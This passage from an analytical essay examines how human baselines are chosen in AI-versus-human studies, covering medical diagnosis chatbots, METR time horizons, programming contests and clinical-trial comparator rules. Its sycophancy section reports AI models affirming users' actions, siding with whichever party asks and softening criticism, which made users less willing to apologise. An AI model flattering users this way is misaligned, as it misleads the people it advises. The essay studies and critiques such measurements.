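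For the 98 patients who completed both steps, three doctors rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

AMIE no longer had a large lead over doctors, even though it ran on a newer model. This time the patients were real, the doctors had their usual tools, and AMIE couldn't see the records or examine anyone. We can't tell which of these changes mattered most. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues wanted each side to work as it naturally would, but they acknowledge that the comparison favoured the clinicians, who had more information. Some of that information came from AMIE, so the baseline is clinicians with AMIE's help, although in 16 of 60 surveys the clinician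 had not had a chance to read its notes. AMIE was also at a disadvantage in the ratings, because the researchers disguised the source of the two lists of diagnoses by cutting them to the same length, and AMIE's was usually longer.

The study also reports that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the clinician's own judgement. The 90% therefore partly measures how often AMIE agreed with the clinicians, and can't show that AMIE was more accurate than they were.

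Of all these studies, this one has the best comparator for a claim about current alternatives, because the patients would have seen these clinicians anyway. The study is too small to show that AMIE was as good as the clinicians, and it excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems.

For now, AI usually beats generalists and junior doctors when both work from text. Results against specialists are mixed, and AI has not kept its lead over primary care clinicians in a setting where the clinicians can see the patient. Both Boston studies probably understate what current models can do, because the emergency study used a 2024 model and the clinic study used Gemini 2.5, from 2025.

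### What people would do without a chatbot

Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom are at home, deciding whether they need a doctor. Without the chatbot, they would search the internet or rely on what they know. Bean, Payne and colleagues used this alternative as their baseline in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. One scenario describes a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Doctors had agreed in advance on the best course of action for each scenario, and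 a separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Much of that success disappeared once a person was involved.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions it in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
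| User includes it in their final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

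The second drop was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which participants got right 43% of the time overall.

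Chatbot users were worse at identifying conditions than the control group, who relied on their usual sources, even though the models on their own did about twice as well as the control group. Claims about how chatbots compare with current alternatives should use the results of chatbot users, because a person at home has to describe the problem and act on the reply.

However, the participants were relaying details from a script rather than describing their own illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models also date from 2024, and a chatbot that asked more questions might avoid some of the first drop.

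AMIE's results in the Boston clinic don't establish that this has already happened. AMIE interviewed real patients, and its list of up to seven suggestions included the final diagnosis 90% of the time. Its first three suggestions included the diagnosis for 75% of patients, not far above the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the older chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, though this comparison is rough because the cases and scoring differ. AMIE's figures also measure only what the AI suggested. In Bean and colleagues' study, accuracy fell most afterwards, when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe, a task that a doctor did for the patients in the clinic.

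## Do chatbots flatter more than people do, and than which people?

Measuring sycophancy requires a standard for how much agreement or praise is warranted. For factual questions, the standard can be the correct answer, so no human baseline is needed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the rise in errors shows how often it gives way to the user.

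When someone asks a chatbot whether they treated their sister badly, there is no established correct answer, so researchers usually compare the chatbot's reply with what people would say. The result is therefore a claim about human norms.

### Where the human answers came from

The best-known figure comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which the journal Science published in March. They report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They tested the models on three sets of text:

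- 3,027 requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users decide who was at fault. In all 2,000, the verdict went against the poster.
- 6,560 sentences in which people describe something potentially harmful that they did or might do, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o sorted each reply into one of four categories: explicit approval of the user's action, explicit disapproval, implicit approval (such as answering the question without commenting on the action) and neutral. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed on only 49% of replies when they used all four categories, but on 84% when they only had to separate explicit approval from disapproval. The researchers therefore left out the implicit and neutral replies:

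affirmation rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

Only one of these two sets, the advice requests, came with human replies. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, lists their sources. Reddit's r/LifeProTips supplied 1,847, r/relationships 983 and r/advice 158, and the other 39 came from ten professional advice columnists. Reddit users therefore wrote nearly 99% of the human baseline.

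The researchers also used the top-voted or best-rated Reddit reply to each post, not a typical one. Readers had therefore picked that reply out of many, and they may prefer a blunt or funny reply to a kind one. When someone confessed to feelings for a younger colleague, the human reply included "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude wrote that keeping a distance from the colleague showed integrity. Claude's answer may well be too generous, but few people would say to a colleague's face what the Reddit user wrote.

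### 49% or 49 points?

The human replies expressed approval in 369 of 943 explicit cases, or 39.1%. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87.4%, which is 48 percentage points higher and 2.2 times the human rate. The Science paper's "48%" for these requests is therefore a difference in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported a relative increase, saying that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user. That would put the models at about 58%, which understates the gap.

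The overall 49% may be the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47 points). If so, it is based on a human rate of zero for the harmful sentences, although nobody measured that rate.

The rates also depend on leaving out most of the replies, including 68.5% of the human ones. The preprint gives enough detail to recalculate the rates with them.

| Advice requests | Humans | Average of 11 models | Ratio of models to humans | Difference |
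|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, as a share of explicit replies | 39.1% | 87.4% | 2.2 | 48 pp |
| Approval, as a share of all replies | 12.3% | 25.0% | 2.0 | 13 pp |
| Disapproval, as a share of all replies | 19.2% | 3.3% | 0.2 | −16 pp |

When every reply is counted in the denominator, the models still approved twice as often as the humans, but the gap falls from 48 points to 13, and two of the models were at about the human rate or below it. The difference in criticism was larger, with the humans disapproving about six times as often as the models.

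The denominator matters even more for the harmful sentences. On average, the models expressed approval in 47% of their explicit replies but only about 10% of all their replies. For GPT-5, the figures were 57% and 4%. Some of the replies that weren't explicit may still have encouraged the user, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

### Posts chosen because the crowd disapproved

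On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, and the human rate was 0%. The human rate had to be 0% because the researchers took each post's top comment as the forum's verdict and kept only posts where that verdict was "You're the Asshole". The ratio of the model rate to the human rate is therefore undefined, since it would require dividing by zero.

Some people may have sided with these posters even though the human rate is zero. If 20% of individual commenters had done so (an invented figure), the ratio would be 2.6 and the gap 31 points. Selecting posts differently could just as easily reverse the result. If researchers picked 2,000 posts in which GPT-4o had blamed the poster, GPT-4o's rate would be zero and humans would appear to flatter more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that their findings held when they used crowd workers' judgements as the baseline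 instead, which is a better test because those judgements did not determine which posts were included.

Another weakness of the 51% figure is that a coin toss would have cleared the poster half the time, since the models had to answer with only a verdict. (When they could reply freely, the rate was 56%.) The figure shows that models often disagree with the forum, but not whether they favour the user or are simply poor judges of these disputes. To find out, we need to know what they do when the user is on the other side.

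Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* with posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and someone else was clearly at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. In one original post, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother tells her she knows nothing. In the rewrite, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter "young and stupid". GPT-4o cleared the daughter in the original and the mother in the rewrite.

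Across 1,591 such pairs, the models cleared both sides 48% of the time on average. Tossing a coin for each story would clear both sides in 25% of pairs, so on average the models favour whoever is asking. But the rate varied widely between models. It was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for one of Meta's Llama models.

This is the best evidence of flattery in either paper because it doesn't depend on how harsh Reddit users are. Reading it as flattery still assumes that a fair judge would never clear both sides. A rewritten story might leave out the worst details or present them sympathetically, and someone who heard only that version could reasonably excuse the teller. The researchers argue that humans would endorse only one side, whatever their values. That is plausible for one person who hears both stories, but in real life the mother and the daughter would each complain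 to a different friend, and each friend could reasonably excuse the one they heard from.

### Politeness and saving face

The ELEPHANT benchmark also measures subtler flattery. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed this into a theory of politeness, in which speakers protect a listener's positive face by showing approval and their negative face by not imposing on them. Cheng, Yu and colleagues define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. They compared the models' replies with the human replies in three ways, using the same 3,027 advice requests.

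| What the reply does | Humans | Models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 22% | 72% | 3.3 | 50 pp |
| Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 21% | 84% | 4.0 | 63 pp |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% | 1.5 | 28 pp |

The choice of humans probably matters most in the first two rows, which also have the largest gaps. Validating feelings and hedging criticism are ordinary politeness. Someone replying anonymously on Reddit has less reason to be polite than someone who will see the listener again, and is also writing to be useful or entertaining to thousands of other readers.

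A fourth comparison has no human baseline. For 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases. Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared this with 50%, which they call random chance, but also give results against a baseline of zero and leave the choice to the reader. Because the 50% is assumed rather than measured in people, the 36-point difference can't show that models challenge people less than other people do.

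Other researchers have started to reuse this human baseline. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through successive stages of training, scores the same crowdsourced replies for its human comparison. If top-voted Reddit comments are unusually blunt, that bluntness will also affect the human comparison in studies like this one.

### Would a friend be any more candid?

Without a chatbot, many people would take a personal problem to a friend, relative or colleague. If the claim is about current alternatives, these are the right people to compare chatbots with, and there are good reasons to expect them to be gentler than Reddit users. Brown and Levinson argue that almost any criticism threatens the listener's face, so speakers soften it or keep it to themselves. People are also reluctant to pass on bad news, which psychologists call the MUM effect.

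In one of the posts that Cheng, Lee and colleagues used in their experiments, a 15-year-old had told her mother, in front of the family, that her aunt had "actually raised" her. The forum and her mother's relatives judged her to be in the wrong, but her father and her aunt told her she had done nothing wrong and owed nobody an apology. A chatbot that agreed with her father and aunt would count as sycophantic by the forum's standard, even though the people closest to her had already told her the same thing.

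In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated comments and expert responses may not capture real social interactions, and that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

Cheng, Lee and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. Users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, so no single human baseline is perfect. The researchers had chosen third parties with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because people often see AI as neutral and objective. Their experiments give this choice some support, since participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. People may discount a friend's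 praise because they know the friend is on their side, but they may not discount a chatbot's praise in the same way.

Friends might also be less flattering than politeness research suggests. Cheng, Yu and colleagues point out that a friend who advises on a quarrel may have to live with the consequences, and may know and care about the other person. That could keep the friend from endorsing everything they hear. According to the reply in Science, whether people with closer relationships would differ more or less from AI "remains an open question".

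How often friends approve could change the headline result or even reverse it. If friends approved in 60% of explicit replies, the models' 87.4% would be 1.5 times the human rate. At 80%, it would be 1.1 times, and above 87.4% the chatbots would be the more critical advisers.

An experiment to settle this would be fairly simple:

1. Recruit people who have recently had a conflict, and ask them to write an account of it as they would for a chatbot.
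2. Have each person discuss it face to face with a close friend, a colleague and a stranger, in random order, and send the same account to a chatbot and an anonymous forum user.
3. Ask each human adviser privately, afterwards, who they think was at fault.
4. Transcribe the conversations, remove anything that identifies the adviser, and have raters score them all for approval and disapproval.

The private answers would show how much criticism people held back. Comparing strangers who spoke in person with strangers who wrote anonymously would separate the effect of the setting from the effect of friendship. Friends would often know things missing from the written account, and the researchers should let them use that knowledge, since it is part of what a friend offers. The main difficulty is that people might be more careful, or kinder, when they know someone is recording them.

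### What flattery does to the person who asks

A defender of the original studies could reply that it doesn't matter what friends do. Someone who asks for advice may want an honest opinion because their friends won't give one. On this view, we should judge a chatbot by whether its advice is accurate or leaves the user better off, even if people commonly flatter each other.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured some of these effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to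 apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the AI's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery also changed what people wrote. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI that wrote them again. These ratings suggest that people don't always like candid advice, even if they say they want it.

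Stanford University (2026) suggests that users may miss the flattery because the models rarely tell them they are "right" and tend to use neutral, academic language. When a man asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

These experiments don't need a human ratio, but they do need a comparator. The researchers used a critical version of GPT-4o, which they instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral adviser and no group that went without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose because flattery made people more self-righteous and how much because criticism made them more contrite. The flattering version approved of users' actions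 about as often as ordinary commercial models did, so the experiments compare a typical chatbot of 2025 with an unusually harsh one.

It is also unclear whether an adviser who persuades more people to apologise is always better. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the user should apologise. But in the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants had probably done nothing wrong.

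In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their judgement by about the same amount either way. If flattery from real friends has a similar effect, whether people are worse off turning to chatbots than to friends still depends on how often those friends flatter them.

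## Which working conditions make a human baseline too weak or too strong?

A baseline can be wrong even when researchers choose the right people, because performance also depends on working conditions. A baseline is too weak if people would do better under the conditions the claim assumes, and too strong if they would do worse or if the AI worked under a handicap it wouldn't normally have. Eight conditions matter most.

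| Condition | The baseline is too weak if | The baseline is too strong if |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People have less time than the job allows | The AI stops after hours while people continue for days |
| Pay | People earn the same however well they do | Bonuses draw out more effort than the job would |
| Practice | People have never seen this kind of task | People train for the task and the AI gets no examples |
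| Tools and references | People can't use their usual sources | The AI can't use tools that its users would have |
| Information | People lack background that colleagues would have | People know things about the case that the AI can't see |
| Number of attempts | The AI submits the best of many tries and people submit their only one | People revise their work and the AI's first answer counts |
| Test items | The AI saw the answers in training | People answer easier items, or choose their own |
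| Blinding of raters | Raters know which answers are the AI's and expect them to be better | Raters know and mark them down |

### Time

The best-known test of time limits is RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published in 2024. AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, split across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The reported ratio of agent to expert scores could therefore have been 4 or 0.5, depending on the time limit. METR gave the program everyone started with a score of zero, which inflated the ratio while the experts had made little progress.

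Programming contests show a similar pattern. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 40 past contests from the Japanese site AtCoder. The problems, such as planning delivery routes, have no known perfect solution, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. Each contestant's score depends on their rank in the contest.

| | Short contests | Long contests |
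|---|---|---|
| Time for people | About 4 hours | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Time for the AI | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Average human score | 1252 | 1257 |
| o4-mini-high | 1677 | 1307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1389 | 1301 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1293 | 1114 |

OpenAI's o4-mini-high led the average human by 425 points in short contests but by only 50 in long ones. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly ahead in short contests and clearly behind in long ones. But the AI had four hours in both formats, so these results don't show how it would have performed with a week. Long contests also tend to set problems that reward deeper, repeated refinement, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the problems from the effect of time.

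RE-Bench and ALE-Bench both used models that are now old. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The point at which people overtake AI has therefore probably moved to longer tasks.

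People keep more of an advantage on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What METR's human timings depend on

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's main measure, the time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Any working condition that slows people down therefore lengthens the AI's horizon and makes the AI look more capable.

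Missing information about a project can make a human baseline too weak. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably too long for this reason, and compares these people to new hires or freelancers. The AI also lacks this background, so comparing the two is fair. The human time is misleading only if a reader takes a "two-hour task" to mean two hours for someone who already knows the code.

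Pay incentives can make a human baseline too weak. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR paid people extra for speed or success, and that some failed by giving up.

Giving up matters because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* explains. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and two others give up after six. METR would take the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is 2.9 hours. Including the other two at six hours each raises the mean to 3.9, and it would be higher still if they had needed longer to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to account for failed attempts and found that the AI's time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

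Tools shorten human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* says METR let people use AI assistance on the RE-Bench tasks, and expects this to lower the AI's measured horizon. Microsoft, by contrast, made its doctors a weaker baseline by banning them from searching.

A human baseline that allows AI assistance also goes out of date as the assistant improves, so it means little unless the researchers name the AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

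Even accurate human completion times are an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

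### Attempts, test items and raters

An AI can make many more attempts than a person in the same time. In ALE-Bench, o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs per problem. Imajuku and colleagues also built an agent from Gemini 2.5 Pro that wrote about 1,000, a number they consider unrealistic for a person even in a long contest. On ten of the problems, generating and exploring more programs raised the agent's average performance from 1448 to 2285 in short contests and from 1079 to 1474 in long ones, but also raised the cost per problem from $11 to $100.

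These contestants could also test and revise their programs, but forum users in the Zurich experiment had no equivalent of the AI's 16 drafts, so that comparison favoured the AI more clearly.

Scoring can also favour whichever side has made more attempts. AtCoder's ratings reward a contestant's best results and barely penalise bad ones. o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of humans by rating, but in the top 22.3% by average score. Its rating came from 40 contests, while some of the humans had entered as few as five and so had fewer chances of an exceptional result.

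Giving the AI and the humans the same test items removes one source of error, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Takita and colleagues' review of diagnosis studies lacked this protection because most of the studies tested only the AI. The resulting bias can favor either the AI or the humans.

But the same item can be new to a person and familiar to an AI. Imajuku and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on contests held before and after each model's training data ended, and found no notable change. Melanie Mitchell describes a less reassuring case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Mitchell and a colleague rewrote the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols instead of letters, people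 did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The original puzzles had made the human baseline look weaker than it was for this kind of reasoning.

Raters may judge an answer partly by who they are told wrote it. In the crisis-line study, telling raters who had written the replies more than halved GPT-4's lead in compassion, which made the human baseline look stronger. This is a bias if the claim is about the quality of the text. But if a clinic plans to tell patients that a chatbot is answering, the smaller lead is the better guide to how they will react.

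### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is capable of, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should also apply this distinction to AI. A low score may reflect an obstacle in the test rather than a lack of the ability being tested.

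Mitchell gives the example of Jean Piaget, who noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand that the toy still exists. Many later researchers think that babies do understand, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. AI models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. When Mitchell's group gave models visual puzzles as images, the models sometimes gave the right rule but couldn't apply it because they got the size of the grid wrong.

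High scores can also mislead. When the models correctly answered the same kind of puzzle in text form, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some correct answers therefore came from a rule that might fail on other puzzles.

One of Firestone's remedies is to place similar limits on both sides, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed their AI persuader to human speed. Another is to give both sides similar help, which changed the result in Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). Earlier researchers had found that people handled clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did. But the people had been given instructions and training, while the models got only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a short prompt with a few examples, the larger models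 did better than the people had.

Practice had made the human baseline too strong. A baseline becomes too weak when researchers refine an AI's instructions for weeks and then test people who have never seen the task. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions and tools as the AI, which avoids the most obvious imbalance.

The right working conditions depend on what a study claims, so they are not always equal for humans and AI. Researchers making a claim about human ability should remove obstacles that hide people's competence, but those comparing AI with current alternatives should keep the usual obstacles in the baseline, because their claim is about how people actually perform.

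### Why more tasks can't replace more people

Even under perfect conditions, a small group may be unusually good or bad by chance. Suppose k people, chosen at random, each do m different tasks. Let a be the spread between people, meaning the SD of their true average scores, and s the spread between tasks, meaning the SD of one person's scores from task to task. The variance of the group's average, a measure of its sampling error, is:

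variance = a²/k + s²/(km)

More tasks per person shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of people, however much work each of them does.

Suppose 19 people, the number of canvassers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each do 51 tasks, and s is 20 points. If people are nearly alike and a is 0.7 points, the variance is 0.49/19 + 400/969 = 0.44, and the standard error is its square root, 0.66 points. If people differ a lot and a is 10 points, the variance is 100/19 + 400/969 = 5.68, and the standard error is 2.38 points. A 95% interval then extends nearly 5 points either side of the average.

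| Design | Total tasks | Standard error, a = 0.7 | Standard error, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people, 51 tasks each | 969 | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| 19 people, 510 tasks each | 9,690 | 0.26 | 2.30 |
| 190 people, 51 tasks each | 9,690 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 969 people, 1 task each | 969 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

When people differ a lot, testing ten times as many people cuts the standard error by two-thirds, but giving each person ten times as many tasks barely reduces it. Giving one task each to 969 people reduces the error slightly more, with a tenth of the work. When people are nearly alike, 19 people may be plenty. Treating all 969 results as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 in either case, which is far too small when people differ a lot (a = 10).

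METR's timings show how much differences between people can matter. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in those timings as large as the spread between METR's human experts would change the AI's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon could then really be about 4 hours or 23. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which could bias that rate too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

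### Outdated and poorly prompted models

Most problems so far have come from the human side, but researchers can also underestimate the AI. If they test an old model, or test a new one badly, people look stronger relative to AI than they are.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often academic studies use models that are behind the best available. They searched a research database for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Many of these papers have no human comparison.

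The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing minus the score of the best model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year. GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

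The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text report when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Date of testing | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date, if not stated | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier, if not stated | 10.45 |
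| Assumed to be 365 days earlier, if not stated | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The typical study therefore used a model that was already behind the best available, but perhaps by much less than the main figure suggests. Newer models also appear between testing and publication, so the tested model is further behind by the time people read the study.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. Among papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% report whether it was on.

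The time and feedback a model gets can reverse its comparison with people. When Imajuku and colleagues asked o4-mini-high for a program and let it try again only if the program failed to run, it averaged 841 across all contests, below the human average of 1260. With four hours of feedback and revision, the same model averaged 1520.

The audit doesn't show how many published conclusions would change with better models, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any studies. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use older models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference.

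A study can also have both a weak human baseline and an old model, as the AskDocs comparison does. A stronger baseline would probably reduce its ratio of 9.8, while a newer model than GPT-3.5 might increase it. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

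## How should a human baseline be chosen and reported?

Medical researchers have argued about comparators for decades, because a new drug can look good or bad depending on what the other patients in the trial receive. Their main international guideline is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10, from ICH, which brought together drug regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States to agree on common standards. The guideline is still in force in the European Union, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

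### Control groups in drug trials

A control group shows what would have happened to patients without the new treatment, or with a different one. ICH describes five types of control, and AI studies have a rough equivalent of each.

| Control | What the control group gets | Equivalent in an AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | An identical-looking treatment without the drug | A neutral chat in the persuasion experiments |
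| No treatment | Nothing | People who took the quiz without a persuader |
| Different dose | More or less of the same drug | The AI persuader slowed to human speed and length |
| Active | A different treatment | Canvassers and debaters |
| External | Varies, since these patients are outside the trial | Doctors' scores reused from an earlier study |

ICH distinguishes between testing whether a treatment works at all and testing whether it works better than another. Hackenburg and colleagues could test both in their persuasion experiments because they included a neutral chat as well as human persuaders. ICH says that using more than one kind of control is often an advantage. It has serious concerns about external controls, because the people in them may differ from those in the trial in unmeasured ways.

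The guideline also warns against unfair comparisons. A drug can seem weaker because its patients received too low a dose. A trial favours the new drug if many of its patients had already failed to improve on the older one. In a trial of painkillers, early measurements favour the drug that acts fastest, while later ones favour the drug that lasts longest. AI studies have similar problems. A doctor's hurried forum reply, like too low a dose, understates what doctors can offer. The sycophancy researchers tested models on forum posts where people had already judged against the poster. The AI's lead in persuasion was about four times as large straight after a conversation as it was months later.

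A study comparing an AI with experts also needs assay sensitivity, which in a clinical trial is the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. When a new drug and an old one give the same result, both may have worked or neither may have. Similarly, a test on which an AI matches experts can't show that the AI has reached expert level unless the test can separate experts from novices. In the crisis-line study, raters scored trained responders no higher than hand-picked crowd workers, so either the training doesn't help people write single messages or the test couldn't detect that it does.

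Researchers who want to show that one treatment is about as good as another must decide beforehand how much worse it could be and still pass. ICH requires this margin to be no larger than the smallest effect the older drug reliably has, since otherwise a useless drug could pass. When a slowed AI persuader was compared with coached debaters, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, and the interval for the difference between them and the AI ran from −1.7 to 1.6 points. With a margin of 12 points, an AI that persuaded nobody could have passed. The AI would have passed even with a margin of 2 points, which is a demanding test, because at the worse end of the interval it still kept more than 80% of the debaters' effect. Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence that two performers are about equally good, since small studies often miss real differences.

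### Usual care and ideal conditions

"Standard practice" can mean the care patients actually get or the care guidelines recommend. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019) call the first "usual care" and the second "standard of care" in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*. They were members of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened to settle disputes about comparators. They suggest that researchers can improve usual care for the trial if it falls short of the standard. An AI study can likewise use as its baseline either the messages a clinic's staff actually send or the messages they would write if they had time to follow their training.

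The panel agreed unanimously that the best comparator is the one that gives the clearest answer to the trial's main question. It rejected the common view that a stronger comparator always makes a more rigorous study.

An explanatory trial tests a treatment in ideal conditions to find out what it can do at its best, while a pragmatic trial tests it in ordinary conditions to help people decide whether to use it. Most trials are somewhere in between. A claim about how an AI compares with current alternatives needs a pragmatic study, and a claim about human ability needs one that shows people at their best. The comparison is a problem when researchers test the AI in ideal conditions and people in ordinary ones, for example by refining the AI's instructions, selecting its best output and comparing that with what people produce on an ordinary working day.

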